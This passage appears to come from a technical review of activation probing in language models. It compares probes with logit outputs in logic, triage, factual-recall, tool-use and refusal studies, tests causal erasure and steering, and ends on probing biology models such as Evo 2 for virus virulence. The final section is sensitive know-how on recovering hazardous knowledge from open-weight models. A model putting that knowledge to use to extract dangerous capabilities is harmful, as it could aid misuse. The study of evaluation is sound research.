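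The logic probe's AUROC was no more than 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at around layer 16, whereas the triage probe did almost as well at layer 0 as at its best layer. Most of the information the logic probe used must therefore have come from the model's processing of the text. Some of that information had nothing to do with logic. A probe on the conclusion alone reached 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. The premises mattered most for invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what. For these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

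The logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES on every trial, even for the conclusions it ranked lowest.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single threshold, $\tau$, to the margins for 29 structures. On the remaining structure, they counted the answer as YES only if $m > \tau$. Repeating this for every structure gave an average $\tau$ of 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well. That method needs no labelled examples, but it assumes half of the conclusions are valid, and a clinic would rarely know the share of hazardous messages in advance.

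By our calculation, the best possible accuracy for an AUROC of 0.887 is about 80% under the normal curves described earlier. The new threshold therefore recovered about as much accuracy as was possible using the margin. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the change in threshold accounts for about 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe. The other 9 points reflect information that the probe could use but the margin didn't capture.

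Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, almost exactly as much as the fitted threshold did. The examples seem to work mainly by shifting the margins, because the average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 while the ranking of the trials stayed broadly similar (a rank correlation of 0.79). Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margin could reach that accuracy, so the extra tokens probably let the model compute something new.

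Larger models in the same family had much less to repair.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008, and the confidence interval for that lead extends almost to zero at 8B. On this task, someone with access to the larger models' logits would gain very little from also seeing their activations.

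The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted all of these as wrong. Its accuracy on the rest was 93.7%. This problem is not one of the three failures in the table. The phrase list in the triage study caused a similar one.

The threshold a model needs also depends on the prompt. The researchers tested five models with three phrasings, several pairs of answer words and two orders of the options. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with similar margins, but 63% to 75% where the margins had shifted by two standard deviations. A team using this fix would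 have to refit the threshold whenever it reworded the prompt.

Meaningless labels caused a failure that changing the threshold can't fix. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, its margin AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked almost every pair backwards. The margin still contains as much information as one with an AUROC of 0.97, but using it requires knowing to reverse the sign.

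### The maze control

A logic probe can score higher by detecting conclusions that merely sound implausible. To remove that cue, Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which an ant follows moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Every false position is the true end point of some other path, so true and false positions look alike. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

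Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, both close to chance, so there was little information for either to detect. The probe's low score is a useful check on the method, because a procedure that found hidden knowledge in every case would not be informative.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Most of this shortfall comes from the readout direction, because even the best threshold on the margin would barely beat guessing. The same model's errors came mainly from the threshold on the logic task and from the readout direction on the maze task. We can't tell from two synthetic tasks in English, on models of at most 8 billion parameters, which pattern is more common in medicine. As we have already seen, a misplaced threshold can't fully explain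 the triage answers.

### What the answer's own text gives away

Most studies of hidden knowledge have the model write an answer and then test whether a probe predicts if it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tried this, by having the models write the conclusions themselves. Two large language models graded the conclusions, and probes appeared to predict correctness well.

But a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did at least as well as the probe on new structures. For the 4B model, under the strict definition of correctness, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can detect from the text alone.

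Simple keyword-based labels made the problem worse. 15.7% of conclusions shared enough keywords with the reference to be marked correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5% under the strict definition. Activations preserve features of the text, including these keywords, so a probe could predict the labels without any information about validity.

A researcher who lets a model write freely has to compare the probe with a text-only baseline as well as with the logits. The need for this baseline doesn't refute every claim of hidden knowledge, because a wrong surname looks much like a right one, whereas a small model's broken logical conclusion is easy to spot.

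### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make the most careful case for knowledge beyond the output probabilities. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks possible answers to a question about it:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

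$K$ is much like an AUROC calculated separately for each question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, and counted how many of the eight pairs each method got right by scoring the correct answer higher. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would generate them put BMW first and got three pairs right. P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, got five right, and a linear probe got all eight.

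The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model label each one. For every model and type of question, the probe had a higher average $K$ than any output score. The relative difference averaged 40% (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50) and ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma.

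$K$, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced threshold can't explain this result. Villuri and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they say that most of the hidden knowledge reported in earlier work is already in the logits. They showed this for their own logic task, which asked the model to check an answer rather than produce one.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Like the YES–NO margin, P(True) has the model check an answer, and it outperformed the other output scores in every comparison that Gekhman and colleagues ran. It also accounts for the small gap in Llama. Much of the information that looks hidden when a model produces an answer becomes visible when it checks one. The studies disagree about how much remains hidden after that, which varies a lot between models.

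Part of the remaining gap may arise because the probe was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the three output scores had no training. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, including a classifier trained on a few dozen logits. Such a classifier might close some of the gap, given how much Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered from that many logits. A text-only classifier trained on the same labelled answers would also be worth testing, because some record labels are the right answer far more often than others.

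On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate, even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The probe's positive examples were answers the model gave when it picked its most probable tokens, and its negative examples were wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, so it could have merely learned to favour likely answers. That would not explain this result, because such a probe would rank a never-generated answer low.

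The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy was 32.0% when the correct answer was added to the candidates whenever it was missing, but a user can't do that without already having the answer.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied the related question of whether a probe can detect that an answer is wrong. They tested four models on ten datasets and found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to probe is "Hartford". On trivia questions, a probe at that position reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 0.71 at the last token of the full answer and 0.75 for the best score based on logits. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's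 lead over the logits was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the probe rarely did better than the logits alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. A probe's advantage on the kind of question it was trained on may therefore depend on cues specific to that kind. These cues could reflect how the model handles the task or accidental features of the data.

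A probe can also do well on this test by detecting hard questions, since models get those wrong more often. In the logic experiment, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe that read the activations before the answer began. Comparing answers to the same question removes this shortcut. Orgad and colleagues did so by sampling 30 answers per question and keeping the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error.

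Those large gains came partly from how the questions were grouped. One group consists of questions where the model repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once. Taking the most common answer always fails in that group, so almost any other method would look good in comparison. Choosing randomly among the 30 samples is the fairer baseline there. Even so, being able to pick out right answers to a single question is better evidence of factual knowledge than a high AUROC across questions.

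### The same triage cases in two answer formats

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* tests the effect of changing only the answer format. The researchers gave three models 60 patient descriptions in two versions. In one, the model replied freely. In the other, the description was followed by instructions to pick a letter for one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. The researchers also trained probes to detect which cases might need emergency care. The last two columns below give the probes' AUROC, first for multiple choice and then for free text.

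| Model | Accuracy, multiple choice | Accuracy, free text | Probe on the patient's description | Probe at the token before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Multiple choice made the smallest model worse and the other two better. With 60 cases, Qwen's difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), but the differences for the two Gemma models are less likely to be (p = 0.031 for each). Changing the format of the original triage experiment might therefore widen or narrow its gap, depending on the model.

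The probes detected emergencies from the description equally well in both formats. The design almost guarantees this, because the description comes before the multiple-choice instructions, and later tokens can't affect the activations of earlier ones. Any effect of the format has to arise as the model processes the instructions and produces its answer.

For Gemma 3 4B, the researchers found a more specific cause. In all 14 cases that the model got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was to see a doctor within weeks, when the patient needed to see one within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers then reassigned the letters to the options in all 23 other ways, and average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to the free-text figure. The model's choices followed the content of the options more than their letters, so it wasn't simply favouring one letter. Its preference for certain advice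 seems to have interacted with the original arrangement to lower accuracy. As in the logic task, a detail of the question changed the answers although the model had the same information about each case.

The probes' lower scores at the last token before the answer are harder to interpret. When the model answers in free text, it only has to predict the first word of its reply at that token. It can attend to the description again later, when it writes its advice, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that information was lost.

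In multiple choice, the model picks its letter at this point. Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, although the probe there did no better than chance. Half of the cases accept two letters, which makes 75% easier to reach. Still, if Qwen's choices depended on urgency at all, its final activation at that token must have contained some information about urgency. The probe may have missed it because it read layer 31 of 36, used features from a sparse autoencoder with a reconstruction error of about 34%, and had only 60 cases to learn from. Applying the unembedding weights for the four letters to the final activation would test more directly what reached the answer.

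### Evidence grades that models don't state

A probe can also outperform a model's answers because researchers trained it on labels that the model was not given. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 models represent how well the evidence supports a medical claim, graded as high, moderate, low or very low. Linear probes predicted the grade with a median AUROC of 71.8%, averaged over the four grades. When asked directly, the models named the right grade 22.2% of the time, compared with 47% for the probes. The 22.2% figure excludes six models that gave no usable grades.

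Accuracy is a poor measure here for both the probe and the model, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims are graded "low". A program that always answers "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the typical probe. The study instead compares both accuracies with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

Rank correlation is more informative, because a model gets no credit for always giving the same grade. The median correlation with the true grades was 0.34 for the probes' scores and −0.03 for the models' stated grades. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, the correlation for stated grades rose to 0.08. The difference between the probes and the answers is real, but these correlations don't show what information the probes used.

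The probes mostly detected vocabulary. A classifier that saw only the words and short character sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than any of the probes. Adding the activations to this classifier didn't improve the result for any model. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on claims from two grading systems and tested them on a third, AUROC fell to 52.0%.

The dataset's composition explains much of this. About 96% of the graded claims come from a single database of clinical trials, and none of those has the grade "high". A probe can identify "high" claims just by detecting that they come from a different source, and the average AUROC gives this grade as much weight as each of the other three. Within a single source, the median AUROC was 59.9%. By our calculation, a probe that identified every "high" claim by its source and scored 59.9% on each of the other grades would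 average 70%, close to the reported 71.8%.

The grades for the trial database also depend on cut-offs that a model couldn't be expected to guess. Tayebi Arasteh sorted the trials by an automated score for risk of bias and labelled the best band "moderate", the middle band, with roughly half of the trials, "low", and the worst band "very low". A probe trained on thousands of these labels can learn which words go with each band, but a model asked to rate one claim can't tell that "low" means the middle of this collection. The claim also describes what the trial found, which may reveal little about how well the researchers ran it. The model's stated grades could therefore disagree with the labels even if it judged the evidence sensibly.

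## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers edit the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The results are easy to misread, because an edit can leave the information in place or change an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### One label, written twice

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with an activation of only two numbers. Let $y$ be 1 for a hazardous message and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose the activation contains this label twice:

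$$h = (y, y)$$

A probe can decode the label perfectly from the left copy even when that copy has no effect on the model's answer, because the later layers may read only the right copy. They may also read neither copy, in which case the label plays no part in computing the answer.

A probe's direction is causally sufficient if adding it to the activations changes the model's behaviour, and causally necessary if removing the information it carries changes the behaviour. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the model stores two copies of a hazard bit, left and right, and flags a message if either copy is 1. Setting the left copy to 1 for a harmless message makes the model flag it, but the model still flags a hazardous message when the left copy is set to 0, because the right copy is still 1.

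### Deleting one direction

The most common removal test projects the probe's direction out of the activation. With $w$ scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

The edited activation $h'$ has no component along $w$, so the original probe gives every case the same score. The researcher lets the model continue from $h'$ and measures its accuracy. Researchers usually treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model relies on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

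Both readings assume that the edit removed the property. In the two-copy example, a probe that reads the left copy has $w = (1, 0)$, so the edit gives $h' = (0, y)$. A new probe can decode the label from the right copy as well as the old probe did from the left. If the model reads the left copy, its answers stop depending on the label, even though the label is still in the activation. If it reads the right copy, its answers don't change, even though they depend entirely on the label.

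Jiang checked how often this happens in five types of small network, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string has had an odd number of 1s so far (parity), combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the edited activations. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. The deletion lowered task accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. The edit had removed neither the bracket depth nor the parity, but these drops alone would suggest that the networks needed the depth and not the parity.

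The same thing happens in larger language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used a probe to identify which of eleven languages a prompt was in, testing four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated a ten-dimensional subspace associated with language and projected it out of the activations. The original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, but new probes trained on the edited activations scored above 99.7%.

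The outcome depends on which direction the researcher deletes. In the two-copy example, the difference between the class means points along $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Projecting out this direction gives $h' = (0, 0)$, which removes both copies. This fits the earlier results on harmful prompts, where a new probe did poorly after Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means but did well after Shah and colleagues removed a trained probe's direction. A researcher can check whether a copy remains by fitting a new probe after the deletion.

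### Deleting until no linear probe works

If one deletion isn't enough, the researcher can repeat it. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher fits a probe, projects its direction out, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. If the columns of $W$ are the $k$ deleted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the combined edit is

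$$h' = h - W W^{\top} h$$

A newer method called LEACE achieves linear erasure with a formula instead of repeated fitting.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied iterative nullspace projection to a running model and measured how its behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the task depends on that property.

Deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they contain, so Jiang compared each erasure with the deletion of a random subspace of the same size. The measure is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the edit destroys:

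$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{edited accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

On parity and permutations, where deleting one direction had seemed harmless, erasure caused a relative drop of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Erasing random subspaces caused a drop of at most 0.04. Jiang then repeated the test on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the parity and bracket tasks.

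| Model and task | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Chance | Relative drop, erasure | Relative drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 53.8% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 63.5% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 42.0% | 9.1% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 49.2% | 9.1% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results reverse the conclusion from single deletions, but the erasure in these models was partial. Jiang stopped after 256 of the 768 possible directions, and by then the probe had fallen to chance in only 4 of 16 training runs. The drops also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

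Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. They could also overstate the role of parity, because 256 directions that help predict it may contain other information the model uses. A random subspace controls for the number of directions but not for their importance. A stricter control would erase a different property that is just as easy to decode and irrelevant to the task.

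One small Mamba network shows that a model can perform a task without linearly decodable information. Erasing 23 directions at its last layer brought a new parity probe down to 51.4%, but the network's accuracy on the task didn't change. The network must still have encoded parity in a form that the linear probe didn't detect.

Erasing a clinical hazard this way would take far more data than the triage study had. Jiang fitted probes on as many as 64,000 labelled positions, whereas the triage set has only 400 cases, with 3,584 coordinates per activation. With so few cases, a new probe might do no better than chance on held-out messages even if the hazard information remained.

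### Adding a direction

Steering tests whether the probe's direction is sufficient to change the model's answers, but only if the researcher also tries a random vector of the same length, since adding any large vector will change some answers. The triage study did not include this control at its strongest steering setting.

Even an edit that clearly outperforms a random one can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed this for edits that copy part of one input's activation into another's. According to Jiang's summary, such an edit can change the output as if a feature had changed, while acting through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

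We can build a small example. Let $h = (c, d)$, where $c$ is the hazard label but no later layer reads it. The other number, $d$, is 0 for every real message, although the later layers would respond if it changed. The model's usual answer depends on something else entirely. Now take $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and replace a harmless message's component along $v$ with that of a hazardous message. The harmless activation is $(0, 0)$ and the hazardous one is $(1, 0)$, so

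$$h' = (0,0) + \big[(1,0) \cdot v\big]\,v = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The researcher chose $v$ because it separates the two classes. The edit raises $d$ to ½, and the model then responds as if the message were hazardous. But $d$ does not vary across real messages, so the model can't be using it to recognise hazards.

Punglia and colleagues found a behavioural counterpart when they tried to improve mathematical reasoning by suppressing language-specific variation in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the version of the edit with the highest accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%. However, the share of answers in the same language as the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Switching the worked examples in the prompt to English or Chinese produced similar gains in accuracy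 and even more answers in the wrong language. The edit may therefore have helped mainly by getting the model to switch to a language it handles better.

### A truth probe with a causal effect

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give incorrect answers and asked it to label statements as "True" or "False". The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 under these instructions. Projecting out its direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers, while deleting 16 random sparse autoencoder features flipped 0.7%. This probe's direction therefore has a causal effect on the answers, despite the paper's title.

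The random features are a weak control, because most features are inactive on any given input and deleting them barely changes the activation. Tiwari and colleagues' comparison of two other sets of 16 features is more informative. The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's weights made up 13.9% of the activation's length, and deleting them flipped 6.1% of answers. The second set ranked highly both for alignment with the probe and for estimated influence on the answer. It made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, but deleting it flipped 12.1% of answers. A probe's largest weights are therefore a poor guide to which parts of the activation drive the answer.

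Of the 90 answers that flipped when the researchers deleted those influential features, 86 went from "True" to "False". Deleting a feature removes its average value as well as its variation, so it can shift the logit margin in the same direction for every statement. As with the misplaced thresholds discussed earlier, such a shift could flip answers close to the threshold even if the model distinguished true from false as well as before. Setting each feature to its average value instead of zero would separate the two effects.

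The 18.1% also doesn't measure how much the model's answers depend on information about truth. The other answers might have stayed the same because the model didn't need that information, or because the information survived elsewhere in the activation. Training a new probe on the edited activations would help distinguish these two explanations.

The same problem affects a proposed check for safety probes that adds a removal test to the usual tests of detection and steering. A direction passes if projecting it out causes a statistically significant change, with the expected sign, in how often the model refuses or flatters the user. A failure is taken to mean that no linear direction at that layer controls the behaviour.

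Jiang's results undercut that conclusion, because one deletion barely affected the parity networks, while many made them fail. Even for a single direction, two ways of fitting it can give opposite results. In Gemma-2, projecting out the difference in means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. When the direction was fitted after removing the largest source of variation within the classes, projecting it out lowered the rate by 17 points. Passing the check is better evidence, but only that this direction influences the behaviour, not that the edit removed the information or that the model needs it.

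### Deciding when to call a tool

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. The models had to decide when to use the tool. The researchers defined need separately for each model, counting the tool as needed for a question if the model gave a wrong answer at least once in ten attempts without it.

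The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they needed, in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling the calculator unnecessarily, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly erred by not calling it when needed.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both often worked, but their directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, where the model chooses its next token. Most mismatches between need and tool use occurred on questions where the need probe was right. The researchers conclude that the models usually recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it.

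That conclusion assumes that the probe's classification of need is also the model's. Any accurate classifier of need would attribute most mismatches to a failure to act, even if it only measured the length of the arithmetic expression. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an arithmetic problem's surface form shows its difficulty. Need was harder to decode for factual questions, whose difficulty isn't visible in this way. The angle between the probes is also weak evidence, because an earlier layer could have used the need information to set the action, and the two signals could lie along different directions afterwards.

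The researchers then used the need probe to control whether the model called a tool, by forcing or blocking the token that starts a call. The last column gives our calculation of the mismatch if the model never called a tool, based on how often each model needed one in the full dataset.

| Model and task | Mismatch, unaided | Mismatch, probe decides | Mismatch, never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
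| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement for Qwen on arithmetic, but the probe added much more for Llama. In every row, the probe replaced the model's decision, so the mismatch in the third column is the probe's error rate. The results show that the probe is useful for deciding when to call a tool, but not that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

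### Pushing the model towards the probe's answer

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* goes further by editing the activations and having the model choose an answer. Each prompt lists several pairs of names and tasks, followed by some distracting words and a question about which task belongs to one of the names. If the probe's answer differs from the model's, the researchers add to the activation a vector half its length that points from the model's answer towards the probe's.

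They compared this with a vector pointing towards the correct answer and with a random vector of the same length. The counts below give the number of wrong answers each vector corrected at different stages of the models' training.

| Model and training step | Wrong answers | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
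| Pythia-1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

The probe-guided edit corrected 64% of the fully trained 1.4B model's errors. On all 400 test questions, including those the model had answered correctly, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. At step 8,000, the same method lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%.

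At step 1,000, even the vector towards the correct answer corrected only 9 of 324 errors, so a better probe could hardly have helped. At step 8,000, that vector corrected most errors, but the probe-guided edit corrected 183 fewer. The two edits use the same vector when the probe picks the right answer, so the probe must have picked the wrong answer in at least 183 of the 298 cases.

These results are strong evidence of sufficiency, and the random vectors rule out a general effect of disturbing the model. The paper cautions that the results don't show that the unedited model uses the same direction. The controls also gave a less clear result on real Python code, where the probe decoded the final value of a variable. In one model, pushing towards the probe's value corrected 49% of the errors, but pushing towards a wrong value still corrected 33%. Some of the corrections must have come from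 moving the model away from its original answer, whatever the target.

### Choosing a move in a grid

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons at length before it acts, navigate a text map with walls, a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open, in situations absent from the probes' training data. After reasoning, accuracy was about 89% for both. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way.

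The researchers tried to control the move by editing the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning. A steering vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations in this window with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

Editing the text worked much better. Appending a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct switched the preferred move in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

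The failed steering doesn't show that the model doesn't use its representations of the key or the door. Okcu and colleagues chose the 12-token window because a nonlinear probe could decode how firmly the model had settled on a move there, which is separate from the move it preferred. They didn't steer along the directions of the key and door probes in these experiments. The model could also still attend to the rest of the reasoning, which may explain why replacing the whole window usually didn't change the move.

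### Declining to answer

Some questions have no knowable answer, and a model should decline to answer them. The public dataset SelfAware contains 1,031 unanswerable questions and 2,338 answerable ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe at the last token of the question separated the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

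It also declined 27.4% of the answerable questions, by our calculation from the published counts. Its refusals therefore had a balanced accuracy of about 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. A general reluctance to decline can't explain this, because lowering the threshold for declining would have added refusals of both answerable and unanswerable questions without showing that the model could tell them apart.

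As with some of the hazard probes, the high score may partly reflect the sources of the questions. The answerable questions came from existing trivia and question-answering collections, while the dataset's creators assembled the unanswerable ones separately. A small language model labelled the tested model's behaviour, and people checked its labels on only 15 examples.

Among the unanswerable questions, those the model attempted averaged −1.82 along the answerability direction and those it declined averaged −1.47, where lower values mean less answerable. If the model used this direction to decide whether to decline, we would expect the declined questions to have the lower average. The experiment didn't edit the activations, so this is only correlational evidence against the model using the direction. A direct test would move the activations of answerable questions towards the unanswerable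 end and compare the change in refusals with the change caused by a random vector.

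## Probing models for dangerous technical knowledge

Whether a model uses the information a probe decodes matters less for dangerous technical knowledge, because the worry is that a person will extract that information. Evaluators mainly probe models whose answers give them little to measure. The developer may have trained the model to refuse hazardous questions, fine-tuned it to forget the answers (unlearning), or removed hazardous documents from its training data (filtering).

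In all of these cases, a model may have the knowledge even if its answer is unhelpful. A model that refuses may be able to answer, and an unlearned model may still store facts that it no longer outputs. Only a model trained on filtered data should lack the knowledge altogether, but the filter may have missed some documents, or the model may have inferred some of the knowledge from the permitted ones.

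The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can read its activations or train it further. Li and colleagues note that someone using a model through a developer's interface gets only output tokens and logits, so for that user, the main thing to test is the model's answers.

### What the labels add

Fitting a probe for virulence requires examples whose virulence someone has already measured. Suppose a judge rates 40 bread recipes and a researcher fits a probe to the ratings. If the probe predicts the ratings of new recipes, its success comes partly from the model, which turned each recipe into useful numbers, and partly from the judge's ratings, without which the researcher couldn't have fitted the probe.

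The fitted probe only returns a number for a recipe it is given, so a baker who wants a good recipe still has to get every ingredient, quantity and step right. The baker could write many recipes and keep the one that scores highest, but this works only if one of them is good and the probe still ranks recipes well when they differ from the 40 it was fitted on.

### Virulence in a model trained without human viruses

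Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, predicts the next nucleotide (one of DNA's four "letters") much as a language model predicts the next token. To reduce misuse, its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) tested whether a version with 7 billion parameters could still help predict how virulent a virus is.

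The researchers used 369 published measurements of influenza A in mice. Each label was the dose that killed half the animals, so they fitted a linear regression instead of a yes-or-no classifier. They trained it on 37 examples and tested it on the other 332. At the best layer, the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.46, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

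Wei and colleagues emphasise that this was 77% higher than the best result from Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with the same number of layers and activations of the same length. That puts Llama at about 0.26. Squaring the correlations shows that the Evo 2 probe accounted for about 21% of the variation in the measurements and the Llama probe for about 7%. We can also convert a correlation $r$ into the chance of ranking two random viruses correctly, if predictions and measurements follow a joint normal distribution:

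$$P(\text{correct order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives about 65% for Evo 2 and 58% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference suggests that training on DNA helped, but the probe still predicts virulence poorly.

Some of the 0.46 may come from recognising families of related viruses. Wei and colleagues don't describe keeping close relatives together when they split the data, so a probe could learn that one lineage was lethal in the training examples and give its relatives similar predictions. Relatives can have similar continuous values, so this could happen despite Wei and colleagues' argument that a known source of inflated scores in genomic prediction doesn't directly apply because they predict a continuous value across whole genomes. Testing the probe on lineages excluded entirely from training would show whether it relies on relatedness.

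The study also compared the probe with perplexity, the usual measure of how well such a model predicts sequences. For a sequence of $L$ nucleotides $x_1, \dots, x_L$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\right)$$

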